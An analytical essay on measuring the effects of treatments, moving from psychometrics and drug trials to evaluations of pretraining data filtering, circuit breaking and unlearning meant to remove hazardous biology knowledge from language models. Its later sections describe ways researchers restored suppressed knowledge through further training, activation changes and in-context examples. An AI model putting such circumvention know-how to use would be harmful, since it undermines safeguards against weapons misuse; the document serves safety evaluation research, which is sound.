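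The item response model can't show which of these explanations is right, because ζᵢ is the same number whatever caused it. Psychometricians call this pattern differential item functioning, in which people in different groups have the same level of a trait but different chances of giving a particular answer. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) suggests that it may be reasonable to keep such a question if the second trait that affects the answers belongs to the construct, and that testers should remove it otherwise. Testers must therefore decide what the construct includes before they can apply this advice. According to *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), comparing several plausible models can show whether a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices, but not which model describes how people produce their answers.

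Evidence from outside the trials is more helpful. Gilbert and colleagues note that healthy volunteers who take SSRIs get the same side effects. Since these volunteers aren't depressed, the drug must affect sleep and appetite other than by relieving depression. Giving SSRIs to healthy volunteers is therefore a control intervention, much like the scrambled history questions in the previous section's example.

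### How many symptoms, how many patients

Uneven effects also make the average effect less certain. When Gilbert and colleagues let the effect vary by symptom, the standard error of the average rose from 0.027 to 0.052, which is equivalent to losing three quarters of the patients. The larger figure can be roughly reconstructed from two sources of error. The effect's standard deviation of 0.184 across 17 symptoms contributes 0.184 ÷ √17, or about 0.045, and the patients contribute the original 0.027. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.052 (author's own calculation). Recruiting more patients would shrink only the 0.027, so even an infinitely large trial using these 17 symptoms would have a standard error of about 0.045.

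The right standard error depends on the claim. For the claim that SSRIs lower Hamilton scores, only the scale's 17 symptoms matter, and 0.027 is appropriate. For the claim that SSRIs relieve depression, the 17 represent all the symptoms a scale might reasonably have included. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the effect on another such symptom would probably lie between −0.58, a large benefit, and +0.17, a moderate harm. They treat the symptoms as a random sample, but Max Hamilton chose them deliberately, so the range is only a rough guide.

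### When uneven effects look like differences between patients

Doctors have long debated whether antidepressants work better for severely depressed people. A drug that affects some symptoms more than others can appear to work better in severe cases even when it doesn't.

Suppose a scale has one common symptom and one rare one. A drug lowers the log-odds of the common symptom by 1 in every patient and does not affect the rare one. The numbers below are invented, but they follow from the item response model.

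| Patient | Common symptom | Rare symptom | Expected number of symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill, placebo | 50% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Mildly ill, drug | 27% | 5% | 0.32 |
| Severely ill, placebo | 95% | 50% | 1.45 |
| Severely ill, drug | 88% | 50% | 1.38 |

The drug acted the same way on both patients, but it removed 0.23 symptoms from the mildly ill patient and 0.07 from the severely ill one. A researcher who saw only these totals would conclude that it works three times as well in mild depression. The severely ill patient was so likely to have the common symptom that the drug barely changed that probability, and it did not affect the rare symptom, where this patient had more room to improve. If the drug had instead lowered the log-odds of both symptoms by 0.5, the totals would have fallen by 0.14 and 0.15, and the apparent difference would have almost disappeared (author's own calculation).

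Gilbert and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations in which the drug's true effect did not depend on how ill patients were. When the drug's effect on each symptom was strongly correlated with how common that symptom was, the conventional model produced a false dependence on severity. The model with a separate effect for each symptom removed this error. In the real trials, the most common symptoms improved most, with a correlation of about −0.5, but the false dependence did not appear. The estimated dependence on initial severity changed only from −0.015 to −0.024, and neither estimate was distinguishable from zero.

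A developer could make the same mistake when comparing models of different sizes. If an unlearning method mainly damaged answers to easy questions, it would lower a small model's score more than a large model's, because the large model would have been nearly certain of those answers beforehand. The developer might conclude that large models resist unlearning, when the method had weakened both equally.

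### Testing whether an effect depends on the test

In education, the most familiar split is between tests written by the researchers who designed a course and tests written by someone else. Gilbert and Soland (2024), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcome Measures*, examined 45 effects from 30 studies and found that effects were 0.24 standard deviations larger on the course designers' own tests, which tend to stay closer to what the course taught. The designers may have taught to the test, or pupils may have really learned the material and a broad test may have too few questions on it to show the gain.

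Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used*, offer a way to check a single trial. They distinguish a treatment's impact, meaning its effect on the construct, from effects on particular questions that do not come from the construct. Impact should by definition show up on any other test of the same construct, while the other effects are specific to the questions on the test used.

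Their test compares two estimates of the impact. The first combines the effects on all the questions. The second is a robust estimate, which limits the influence of questions whose effects are far from the rest but is less precise. If the treatment acts only through the construct, both estimate the same quantity and should differ only by chance. A gap too large to be due to chance means the reported effect depends on a few unusual questions.

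Suppose a vocabulary course raises scores by 0.1 on eight questions and by 0.9 on two questions that reuse sentences from the lessons. The ordinary average is 0.26, but a robust estimate would be close to 0.1. If the gap of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.05, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the researcher should not expect an effect of 0.26 on a new vocabulary test. These numbers are invented, but effects in real trials can be just as concentrated in a few questions. Ahmed, Bertling, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity of Item-Treatment Interactions Masks Complexity and Generalizability in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found a trial in which one question produced nearly 40% of the whole effect. In 41% of the trials with statistically significant effects, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero once the analysis accounted for variation between questions.

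Halpin and Gilbert applied their method to 34 datasets from 22 education trials. Allowing for question-specific effects substantially reduced the gap between researchers' own tests and independent ones. Gilbert and Soland adjusted for how much the effects varied across questions and how they related to question difficulty, which reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.15. Unusual questions therefore seem to explain part of the gap, but much of it remains.

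A robust estimate is useful only if most of the questions are valid. If an unlearning method stops a model from matching answers to letters, it will distort the results of every question on a multiple-choice test. The two estimates will then agree closely, and both will be wrong. Robust estimation is more informative when the questions come in several formats, but the result will still mostly reflect whichever format has the most questions.

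### Estimating one effect from several measures

If several measures reflect one construct, combining them gives a more precise estimate than any of them alone. To combine them, Fu and Green keep the factor model's assumptions and the requirement that the treatment not change the measurement errors. They also assume that every measure responds at least a little to the construct, that the researcher assigns the treatment at random, and that treating one person doesn't affect another. Under these assumptions, a researcher can rescale the measures to common units and average them, giving the most precise measures the most weight.

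They tried this on an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who sent canvassers door to door to talk with people about undocumented immigrants. Some canvassers exchanged personal stories with residents, and others had a shorter conversation without the stories. A later survey, completed by 1,578 people, provided two outcomes: an index of attitudes towards immigrants and an index of views on immigration policy. After adjustment for people's earlier views, the conversation with stories moved the attitude index by 0.418 and the policy index by 0.689, a ratio of 1.65. The shorter conversation moved them by 0.088 and 0.143, a ratio of 1.63.

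That is almost exactly what we would expect if the measures reflected a single underlying attitude, and a formal comparison did not reject this single-construct model. But even with 1,578 people, the experiment was only a mild test of the model, because the short conversation's effects were smaller than their standard errors of 0.122 and 0.196. The ratio of those effects could have been very different and still consistent with the model.

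Fu and Green also found that item response models can give biased estimates when a treatment helps some people more than others. They first simulated a treatment that raised everyone's level on a construct by exactly 2, and an item response model estimated the effect correctly. They then let the individual effects vary around the same average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate became substantially biased. The model assumes that treatment moves everyone by the same amount and leaves the spread of the group unchanged. The model in the antidepressant study also gives the drug and placebo groups the same spread, but it differs in other ways, so the simulation is not a guide to the size of any bias in that study.

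A different problem arises when a treatment affects a measure other than through the trait being measured, for example by making people more inclined to agree with any survey statement. In another simulation, Fu and Green gave one measure a small extra effect of this kind and found that adding measures without it reduced the error. A developer who adds five multiple-choice tests to an existing one can't count on that, because all six may share the same fault.

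### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many premature heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1986 and involved over 1,700 patients in 27 centres, tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. Before assigning patients to a drug or a placebo, the investigators checked that a drug suppressed each patient's premature beats, so they already knew that the treatment affected this proxy for the risk of death.

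Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased the risk of death. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also trigger fatal rhythms.

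Measuring the proxy more carefully would not have revealed this, because a second heart monitor would also have shown that the premature beats had gone. Untreated patients with more premature beats had been more likely to die, and only counting deaths showed that the treatment had reduced the beats but increased mortality.

The result for a language model could be similar. Suppose further training removes some facts about viruses but also makes the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Its score on a biology test falls, but it becomes more useful to an attacker. Several biology tests might all wrongly suggest that the model had become safer, because none of them measures whether it refuses.

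### From patients to models

A trial has many people and few questions, whereas a developer may have two models and over a thousand questions. The calculation that explained the standard error in the antidepressant study shows the effect of this difference. The second and third rows of the table are invented examples in which effects vary across questions as much as SSRI effects varied across symptoms, and two training runs of the same recipe differ with a standard deviation of 0.1.

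| Study | Error from the choice of questions | Error from the people or training runs | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 symptoms, 5,313 patients | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 questions, one treated and one untreated run | 0.006 | 0.141 | 0.142 |
| 1,000 questions, three treated and three untreated runs | 0.006 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

If the questions are varied, the developer can generalise to new questions far better than the psychiatrists could to new symptoms. But writing more questions would not reduce the main source of error, which is chance differences between training runs. The developer can't estimate those differences from one run of each kind.

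Fu and Green imagine a researcher who has 500 subjects, one measure and $5,000 to spend, where a new measure costs $1,000 and a new subject costs $10. If the existing measure is reliable, the best plan is to buy one more measure and 400 more subjects. If it is unreliable, the researcher should buy two more measures and 300 more subjects. Extra measures reduce only measurement error, and their returns diminish quickly. An AI developer faces the reverse prices, with cheap questions and expensive training runs, so it is tempting to spend everything on questions.

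A developer who uses unlearning can keep a copy of the original model and compare the two versions question by question, whereas a doctor never sees the same patient both treated and untreated at the same moment. Data filtering doesn't provide this before-and-after pair because the filtered model comes from a separate training run.

The methods that compare questions therefore transfer well to AI models. A developer can publish the result for every question, estimate how much the effect varies, and check whether format, subject or difficulty explains the variation, much as the six core symptoms explained half of it for SSRIs. Two models are too few to estimate loadings from how scores vary across individuals. The arrhythmia trial counted the harm itself, which developers cannot do for biological weapons. The closest substitute is to give people a model and measure what they can do with it,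 as researchers have done with novices in a biology laboratory.

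## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

Testing data filtering is expensive because it requires training at least two models from scratch, and few teams have then run several tests of the same hazardous knowledge on them. O'Brien and colleagues did so with a $476,000 computing contract. Their tests disagreed in several places, and they ran enough extra experiments to explain some of the disagreements.

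### The models and the rival safeguard

Each of their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The last 50 billion tokens came from a final stage with more scientific papers and worked questions. Training stopped once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, which left room for scores to fall.

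O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 biology papers. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the final stage. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage. In the final stage, a small classifier restored flagged documents it rated harmless, so the weak filter removed only 5.0% of that stage's documents. The term list was deliberately designed to flag too much. On labelled trial documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

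The 15,231 papers came from a collection assembled by WMDP-Bio's developers, which includes the papers on which the test questions were based. Because the filter targeted the test's own sources, it could lower scores more than it lowers the model's general knowledge of hazardous biology. A test written from unrelated sources could reveal this, but comparing question formats would not, because every format uses the same questions.

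O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that a developer applies to a finished model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Circuit breaking adds small trainable components to several layers. These are trained to leave the activations unchanged on ordinary text, and to turn them at right angles to their original direction on hazardous biology text, so that later layers receive scrambled input. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a variant that searches for ways to bring the knowledge back during this training and trains against them. The two versions performed about equally well overall.

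### Two cleaned tests

The 868-question multiple-choice set and the 1,076-question cloze set are both cut-down versions of WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues made the first by removing 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. On the original test, those models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time without seeing the questions, compared with 46% for always choosing the longest option. The cloze set leaves out only the 197 questions that do not work in that format.

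The cleaning probably removed some good questions too. On the 405 discarded questions, the strong filter lowered accuracy from 73% to 49%. Removing biology papers from the training data should have little effect on a model's tendency to choose the longest answer, so at least some of these questions must have tested knowledge. A model with knowledge of virology can often pick out the one true statement among four without seeing the question.

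The cleaning also left some clues in place, because it discarded a question only if all three models guessed the answer correctly. The three models would score between 27% and 34% on the remaining 868 questions without reading them (author's calculation from the published figures). A model with no relevant knowledge might therefore score well above 25% on the cleaned multiple-choice test.

The two sets also overlap only partly. They must share at least 671 questions, but at least 208 of the cloze questions are missing from the multiple-choice set (author's own calculation). Other models could guess the answers to those missing questions from the options alone.

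### Where the safeguards change places

O'Brien and colleagues trained four filtered models, one for each combination of the keyword filter and the classifier-reviewed filter across the two stages. The last column of the table shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge and language skill.

| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
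| Strong filter (keywords in both stages) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter (keywords, then classifier review) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier review in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Classifier review, then keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters lowered the cloze score to about 25%, the level of random guessing, while the multiple-choice score stayed about ten points above that. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score more than filtering did, but lowered the cloze score less. O'Brien and colleagues chart the circuit-breaking scores without giving numbers, and they describe both differences as slight in the version of the study published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

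With about a thousand questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points (author's calculation), so a slight difference between two safeguards could be due to chance. Filtering lowered the multiple-choice score by about 8 points on average and the cloze score by about 11, and chance is unlikely to explain these drops. The four filtered models were trained separately with different filters, yet they stayed within three points of one another on each test. However, there was only one unfiltered run, so nobody knows how much a second one would have differed.

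The distinct-capabilities reading does not fit this crossover well. The two formats mostly test the same facts, and it is hard to think of one biological ability that filtering removes and another that circuit breaking removes.

Measurement failure explains more of the disagreement. The filtered models' cloze scores are at chance, so the 11-point fall is only a lower limit on what those models lost. Their multiple-choice scores may also have reached a floor, because clues in the options could account for most of the remaining 34% to 37%. If so, both tests show that filtering removed nearly all the knowledge they could detect, and they seem to disagree only because a model without that knowledge scores higher on the multiple-choice test.

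The proportionality test also suggests a problem with the floor of the multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues ran both cleaned tests on six other open models of similar size. Across these and their own unfiltered model, a multiple-choice score one point higher went with a cloze score about 0.6 to 0.9 points higher, depending on which score is used to predict the other. Under the strong filter, the cloze score fell 1.6 points for every point the multiple-choice score fell (author's own calculations). A floor on the multiple-choice test could explain this larger ratio, but a floor on the cloze test could not, because it would have made the cloze score fall less. Seven models are too few for a firm estimate, and they include two pairs in which both are versions of the same model.

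Circuit breaking pushed the multiple-choice score even lower, which unequal floors do not explain. If the filtered models' remaining points come from clues, a model that only lacked the knowledge should earn those points too. Circuit breaking must then have done something more, such as making the model worse at any question full of biological terms, which would be a measure-specific effect. A fairer comparison would test every model in both formats on the questions the two sets share. O'Brien and colleagues have released the models, so anyone can run this test.

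### When the prompt contains the answer

O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write another 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model being tested gets only the question. In the open-book version, it also gets the abstract, which contains the answer.

The filtered models and the unfiltered model did well on the open-book test. Models with circuit breaking did poorly even when the test material included the answer.

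The distinct-capabilities reading fits the filtered models. Recalling a fact is a different ability from understanding a text that states it, and filtering removed facts but left comprehension intact. An attacker who already has the right papers could still use a filtered model to interpret them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool can also search without it, so the model may add little. How much it adds depends on whether the attacker finds the papers hard to find or hard to understand.

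The open-book test also serves as a control for the closed-book test. The filtered models' scores rose when they were given the relevant facts, so it is reasonable to attribute their low closed-book scores to missing knowledge. Models with circuit breaking fail this control. A model that can't answer a question when the answer is in the prompt would score badly on the closed-book test whether or not it had retained the fact, so its closed-book score is little evidence of whether the knowledge is missing.

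A developer might still want that effect, because a model that cannot use documents about pathogens is less helpful to an attacker for as long as the safeguard lasts. The evidence then better supports the claim that the model cannot use this information than the claim that it does not have it.

O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with circuit breaking. Models with both safeguards resisted open-book questions, and they held up better than models with either one alone when the prompt included solved examples. But no model they tested withstood further training on biology followed by an open-book test.

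### Raising scores without adding knowledge

Filtering might have lowered scores simply because the discarded documents included exam questions, which would have left the filtered models with less practice at multiple choice. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training two finished models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing hazardous biology from them.

| Model | Multiple choice before practice | After practice |
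|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Weak filter | 33.9% | 35.8% |

Both models improved by about two points and the gap between them stayed just under ten, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the effect of filtering. The control also lowered both models' scores on a broad knowledge test by two to three points and raised their scores on a test of predicting the last word of a passage by eight to ten. O'Brien and colleagues did not report the same check for circuit breaking, where a problem with the format is more plausible.

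O'Brien and colleagues also altered the filtered models' activations directly. They searched for a small change that made a model answer a separate set of questions correctly, then measured whether the same change also helped on the main tests. It raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but did not have similar success on cloze questions.

If the change had uncovered hidden knowledge of biology, both scores should have risen. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it instead gave the model a general strategy for answering multiple-choice questions, which would be a measure-specific effect. Scoring at chance leaves room to rise, so it doesn't obviously explain why the cloze score didn't. However, the researchers had to search for a separate change for each format, and the search may have worked less well for cloze questions. Trying the cloze version on a model that has the knowledge but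 hides it would help show which explanation is right.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology, expecting that models with false beliefs would score even lower than ignorant ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the collection of biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other replaced the hazardous content with a jumble of school-level facts about cells. They then mixed these documents into the final stage of training. The false documents made models slightly slower to learn the real material later, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on the other measures they were more likely to raise scores than to lower them.

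False statements should not teach a model true ones, so O'Brien and colleagues looked for an explanation specific to the measure. They suggest that the documents made the model familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the questions. That is plausible, but the rewriting may also have left some real information in place. For the subtler version, Claude was instructed to keep common knowledge unchanged, and both versions used real terms in roughly realistic contexts. A model can learn from those contexts which words belong together, which is a small part of knowing biology. One could separate the two explanations by training a model on false documents that use invented terms throughout, then testing it on questions with no clues in the options.

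The result is also a reason for caution when using these tests to compare filters. If a document full of errors can raise a score in several ways, a filter that lets through more biological prose might lead to higher scores even if it lets through no more hazardous facts.

### Durability under later training

O'Brien and colleagues also tested both safeguards by training each model on up to about 300 million tokens of the biology papers and measuring its scores along the way. The filtered models resisted relearning for more than ten times as much training as models with earlier post-training safeguards.

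Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' biology scores, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. General articles contain little or nothing about the specialised questions on the test, so they can't have taught the models the answers. The circuit-broken models must have had most of the knowledge all along but been prevented from using it. Both the multiple-choice and cloze tests showed this, even though they had ranked the two safeguards differently before the training. Circuit breaking's initial advantage on multiple choice therefore didn't show that it left the model with less knowledge than filtering did.

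The durability of filtering is harder to express as a number. Early in relearning, a model scoring near the floor can learn a fair amount before its score moves, because partial knowledge often isn't enough to make the right answer the most probable one. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens is not much training in absolute terms, and that someone able to do a little training could easily do more. In their view, the main obstacle is finding good material. The test and its collection of papers cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely hazardous material might cost more.

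The durability of filtering also seems to depend on what kind of content the developer removes. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another team, one of which had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly less compliant than the unfiltered one after further training on harmful requests, and considerably more compliant when the prompt included examples of compliance. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. If a developer filters out virology and sees no change on a test of harmful compliance, the two measures may in fact reflect distinct capabilities.

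### A single multiple-choice test

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points), and they found no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

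They report this fall of 2.9 points as a 33% reduction, because the unfiltered model had scored only 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The percentage depends heavily on what a model would score without the relevant knowledge. If clues in the options let such a model score 30%, the same fall would be a 78% reduction (author's own calculation). The unfiltered model's 33.7% is also lower than the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues obtained on the biology questions by choosing the longest answer, so it is difficult to know how much of the model's score reflected knowledge.

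The harmful capability was measured only with multiple-choice questions, so there was no second measure that could disagree with the score. The lack of disagreement is therefore not evidence that the score measured the capability well.

The researchers' measures did diverge when they chose a filter. They first compared classifiers on harmful and harmless documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest at 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used the small model to flag documents and Claude to check the flagged ones. Training on text filtered this way slightly increased accuracy on the WMDP questions, whereas filtering with the small model alone reduced it.

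Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A classifier's score on artificial documents was itself a proxy for how well it would filter real ones, and the proxy failed when they checked it against the outcome that mattered. They could check this only because they also trained models with each filter. The outcome was still a single multiple-choice test, so the increase might also have come from a change in how well the model guessed.

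### Filtering single tokens

A document about cheese may mention dangerous bacteria in one sentence. A developer who filters whole documents must either discard the entire document or keep that sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead and measured the result in several ways.

Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, which is too small to show much dangerous capability, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and biology as the related subject that the model should keep. A classifier labelled each token in the training text as medical or not. Loss masking kept the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. Removal also left out that training, and it replaced the medical tokens in the input with a placeholder.

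Rathi and Radford's simplest measure was loss, which is how badly a model predicts a piece of text. To make differences in loss easier to interpret, they estimated how much computing it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical articles as badly as the filtered one. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. They call these compute slowdowns of 7,000-fold and 30-fold.

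The larger figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, is probably less exact than it looks. Rathi and Radford say their models span about a hundredfold range of compute, so the figure seems to require extending the curve beyond the unfiltered models they trained.

Rathi and Radford also warn that loss is a "privileged" measure for loss masking, because the method acts directly on the quantity they later measure. Training reduces a model's loss on each token, and loss masking leaves medical tokens out of that process. A model that processes a sentence stating which drug treats an infection, but never learns to predict that sentence, might still learn the connection and use it in an answer. It would remain bad at predicting medical prose, however, so its loss would exaggerate how much medicine it had failed to learn. Because loss could show an effect that other measures don't, they added tests further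 removed from the training procedure.

| Measure of medical knowledge | Token filtering | Document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on medical articles | 7,000-fold compute slowdown (removal) | About 30-fold compute slowdown |
| Multiple choice on two medical exams | Near chance | Near chance |
| Open answers to health questions | Large fall | Smaller fall |

A cloze version of the exams showed the same pattern as multiple choice. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the models' open answers to questions that the public commonly searches for. According to the main text, token filtering made these answers ten times less correct and four times less coherent and relevant. A figure caption gives a fall of up to twentyfold in correctness and threefold in the other two. The filtered models did not perform much worse on ordinary requests unrelated to medicine, so they had not lost the general ability to write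 a reply.

All the measures therefore show that filtering removed medical knowledge, but they differ on how much more token filtering removed than document filtering. The difference is enormous in loss but much smaller in exam scores, which could hardly show a larger one because both kinds of model score close to guessing. This floor effect is a mild measurement failure, because it hides the size of the difference without reversing the conclusion.

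The fall in correct open answers also partly reflects incoherence. Some replies wandered off the subject or repeated the same word many times, and an incoherent answer can't be correct. Others were fluent but false, which is better evidence of missing knowledge. A developer could separate missing knowledge from incoherence by comparing correctness only among answers that a judge had rated coherent.

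Rathi and Radford found that one measure did diverge. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, especially at larger sizes. Recognising that a word is medical is a different ability from knowing medicine, and a model may manage it just by noticing that the word is unfamiliar, so this result alone does not show that filtering failed. In a further experiment with small models, probes on the token-filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, which requires some knowledge of the subject. The distinct-capabilities reading fits these results well. The surviving ability to recognise medical tokens is also useful, since a developer can train such a model to refuse medical questions.

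The broad agreement in this study is consistent with the crossover that O'Brien and colleagues found. In both studies, filtering lowered scores in every question format. The crossover appeared only when O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with a safeguard that disrupts a finished model. Rathi and Radford made that kind of comparison only on loss, not on their exams or open questions. RMU, an unlearning method, left their largest model with about three times the medical loss that token removal did, but undoing RMU's effect took about one thirteenth as much further training.

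## Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning takes much less compute than filtering because it starts from a finished model. Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains the hazardous material, and the developer trains the model to do badly on it. The retain set contains ordinary text, and training on it helps preserve the model's other abilities.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve unlearning methods on multiple-choice and open-answer tests of the same hazardous biology. Two methods that looked identical on one test looked quite different on the other, largely because of what each method trains the model to do.

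### Three training objectives

Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability that the model gives to the text in the forget set. The simplest way to do this, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards. It keeps pushing long after the text has become improbable, and often wrecks the model. NPO adds a brake. Its loss for one response is

(2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ)

Here r is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. As r falls, the push shrinks in proportion to 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ). Fan and colleagues tried values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, a response that has become a hundred times less probable still gets 77% of the initial push, and one ten billion times less probable gets 18% (author's own calculation). A long passage can easily become that improbable,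 because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The push therefore weakens only slowly, and the loss does not specify what the model should write instead.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations. When the model reads hazardous text x, training reduces

‖M(x) − c·u‖²

where M(x) stands for the activations at a middle layer, u is a random vector and c sets its size. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless input whatever the hazardous sentence was. Circuit breaking, the rival to filtering in the previous section, belongs to the same family.

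Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, making one more probable relative to the other. For unlearning, the preferred response is a rejection such as "I don't know" and the other is the correct answer, so the model learns a coherent response to hazardous questions. NPO adapts DPO by keeping only the unwanted response.

### Equal on one test, unequal on the other

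Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, for 125 steps with each method. Their multiple-choice test was WMDP. In their open-answer test, a small language model judged whether the model's written reply entailed the reference answer, meaning that if the reply is true, the reference answer must be too. They put two worked examples in the prompt so that models would not lose marks just for using the wrong format.

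NPO and RMU reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The table shows the share of open-ended answers with the right content, according to three judges.

| Model | Small judge | Larger judge | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
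| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

NPO and RMU lowered the multiple-choice score by about the same amount, so if a single capability explained both tests, they should have lowered the open-answer score about equally too. Instead, NPO lowered it by 0.68 and RMU by 0.54. NPO may have removed more knowledge without this showing on the multiple-choice test, because both models were already close to the 25% expected from guessing. Or NPO may have damaged the model's ability to write, which only the open-answer test requires.

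The multiple-choice and open-answer tests may differ in little besides the form of the answer. In the one example that Fan and colleagues print, the original model's open answer begins with the letter of the correct option, which suggests that the prompt included the options. If so, the open-answer test would mainly measure whether the model can write out an answer, rather than whether it can recall one without help.

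### Why NPO's low score partly reflects broken writing

The question in that example is about a risk of synthesising the genomes of RNA viruses. The correct option is the re-creation of dangerous pathogens, and both models chose the same wrong letter after unlearning. In the open-answer version, the NPO model repeated a meaningless fragment, and the RMU model wrote a sentence of ordinary words that made no sense. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that RMU's open-answer score may also reflect broken text.

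Fan and colleagues then looked at logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each possible next token. After RMU, the pattern of logits was fairly close to the original model's, but the four answer letters were ranked differently. NPO pushed all four letters down to similarly low values, far below the tokens of the malformed text. The testing software compares only the letters, so it recorded an ordinary wrong answer where the NPO model would have written nonsense.

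NPO also damaged knowledge well beyond biology. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the NPO model scored 0.46 and the RMU model 0.60. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on a different model, Zephyr-7B, which scored 0.58 on MMLU before unlearning, 0.44 after NPO and 0.55 after RMU. Zephyr-7B therefore lost about 42% of the part of its score above the 0.25 expected from guessing after NPO, and about 9% after RMU (author's calculation).

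Broken writing is only part of the explanation. When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, the NPO model's writing broke down again. It solved none of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, while the RMU model solved 90%. Yet the NPO model could still give hazardous answers. The content was right in 28% of its open biology answers, compared with 34% for the RMU model, so the gap between the methods had nearly closed.

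The agreement between the three judges rules out a quirk of one judge, but it does not show how much knowledge NPO removed from the Llama model. All three graded the same replies, and a nonsensical reply does not show whether the model lacked the answer or was unable to write it. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the agreement is evidence of reliability rather than validity.

Some researchers regard nonsense answers as a sign that unlearning has worked. *BLADE* (2026) describes an unlearning method that sometimes produces meaningless tokens when asked about the forget set. It argues that this is targeted forgetting rather than corruption, because replies to other questions remain coherent, and that obvious nonsense misleads users less than a plausible false answer. This defence is reasonable for a method that damages only the answers to hazardous questions, but it doesn't fit NPO, which also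 damaged general knowledge and mathematics. Even when the nonsense is limited to hazardous questions, it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, since a method could produce it by blocking the answer without removing the knowledge.

RMU comes closer to this ideal, but hazardous text can also disrupt an RMU model's answers to harmless questions. *RA²* (2026) compares its own unlearning method with RMU by measuring how closely each model's replies match the wording of the original model's. On general-knowledge questions, both methods scored about 49%. When WMDP material preceded the questions, RMU fell to 28% and the other method to 44%.

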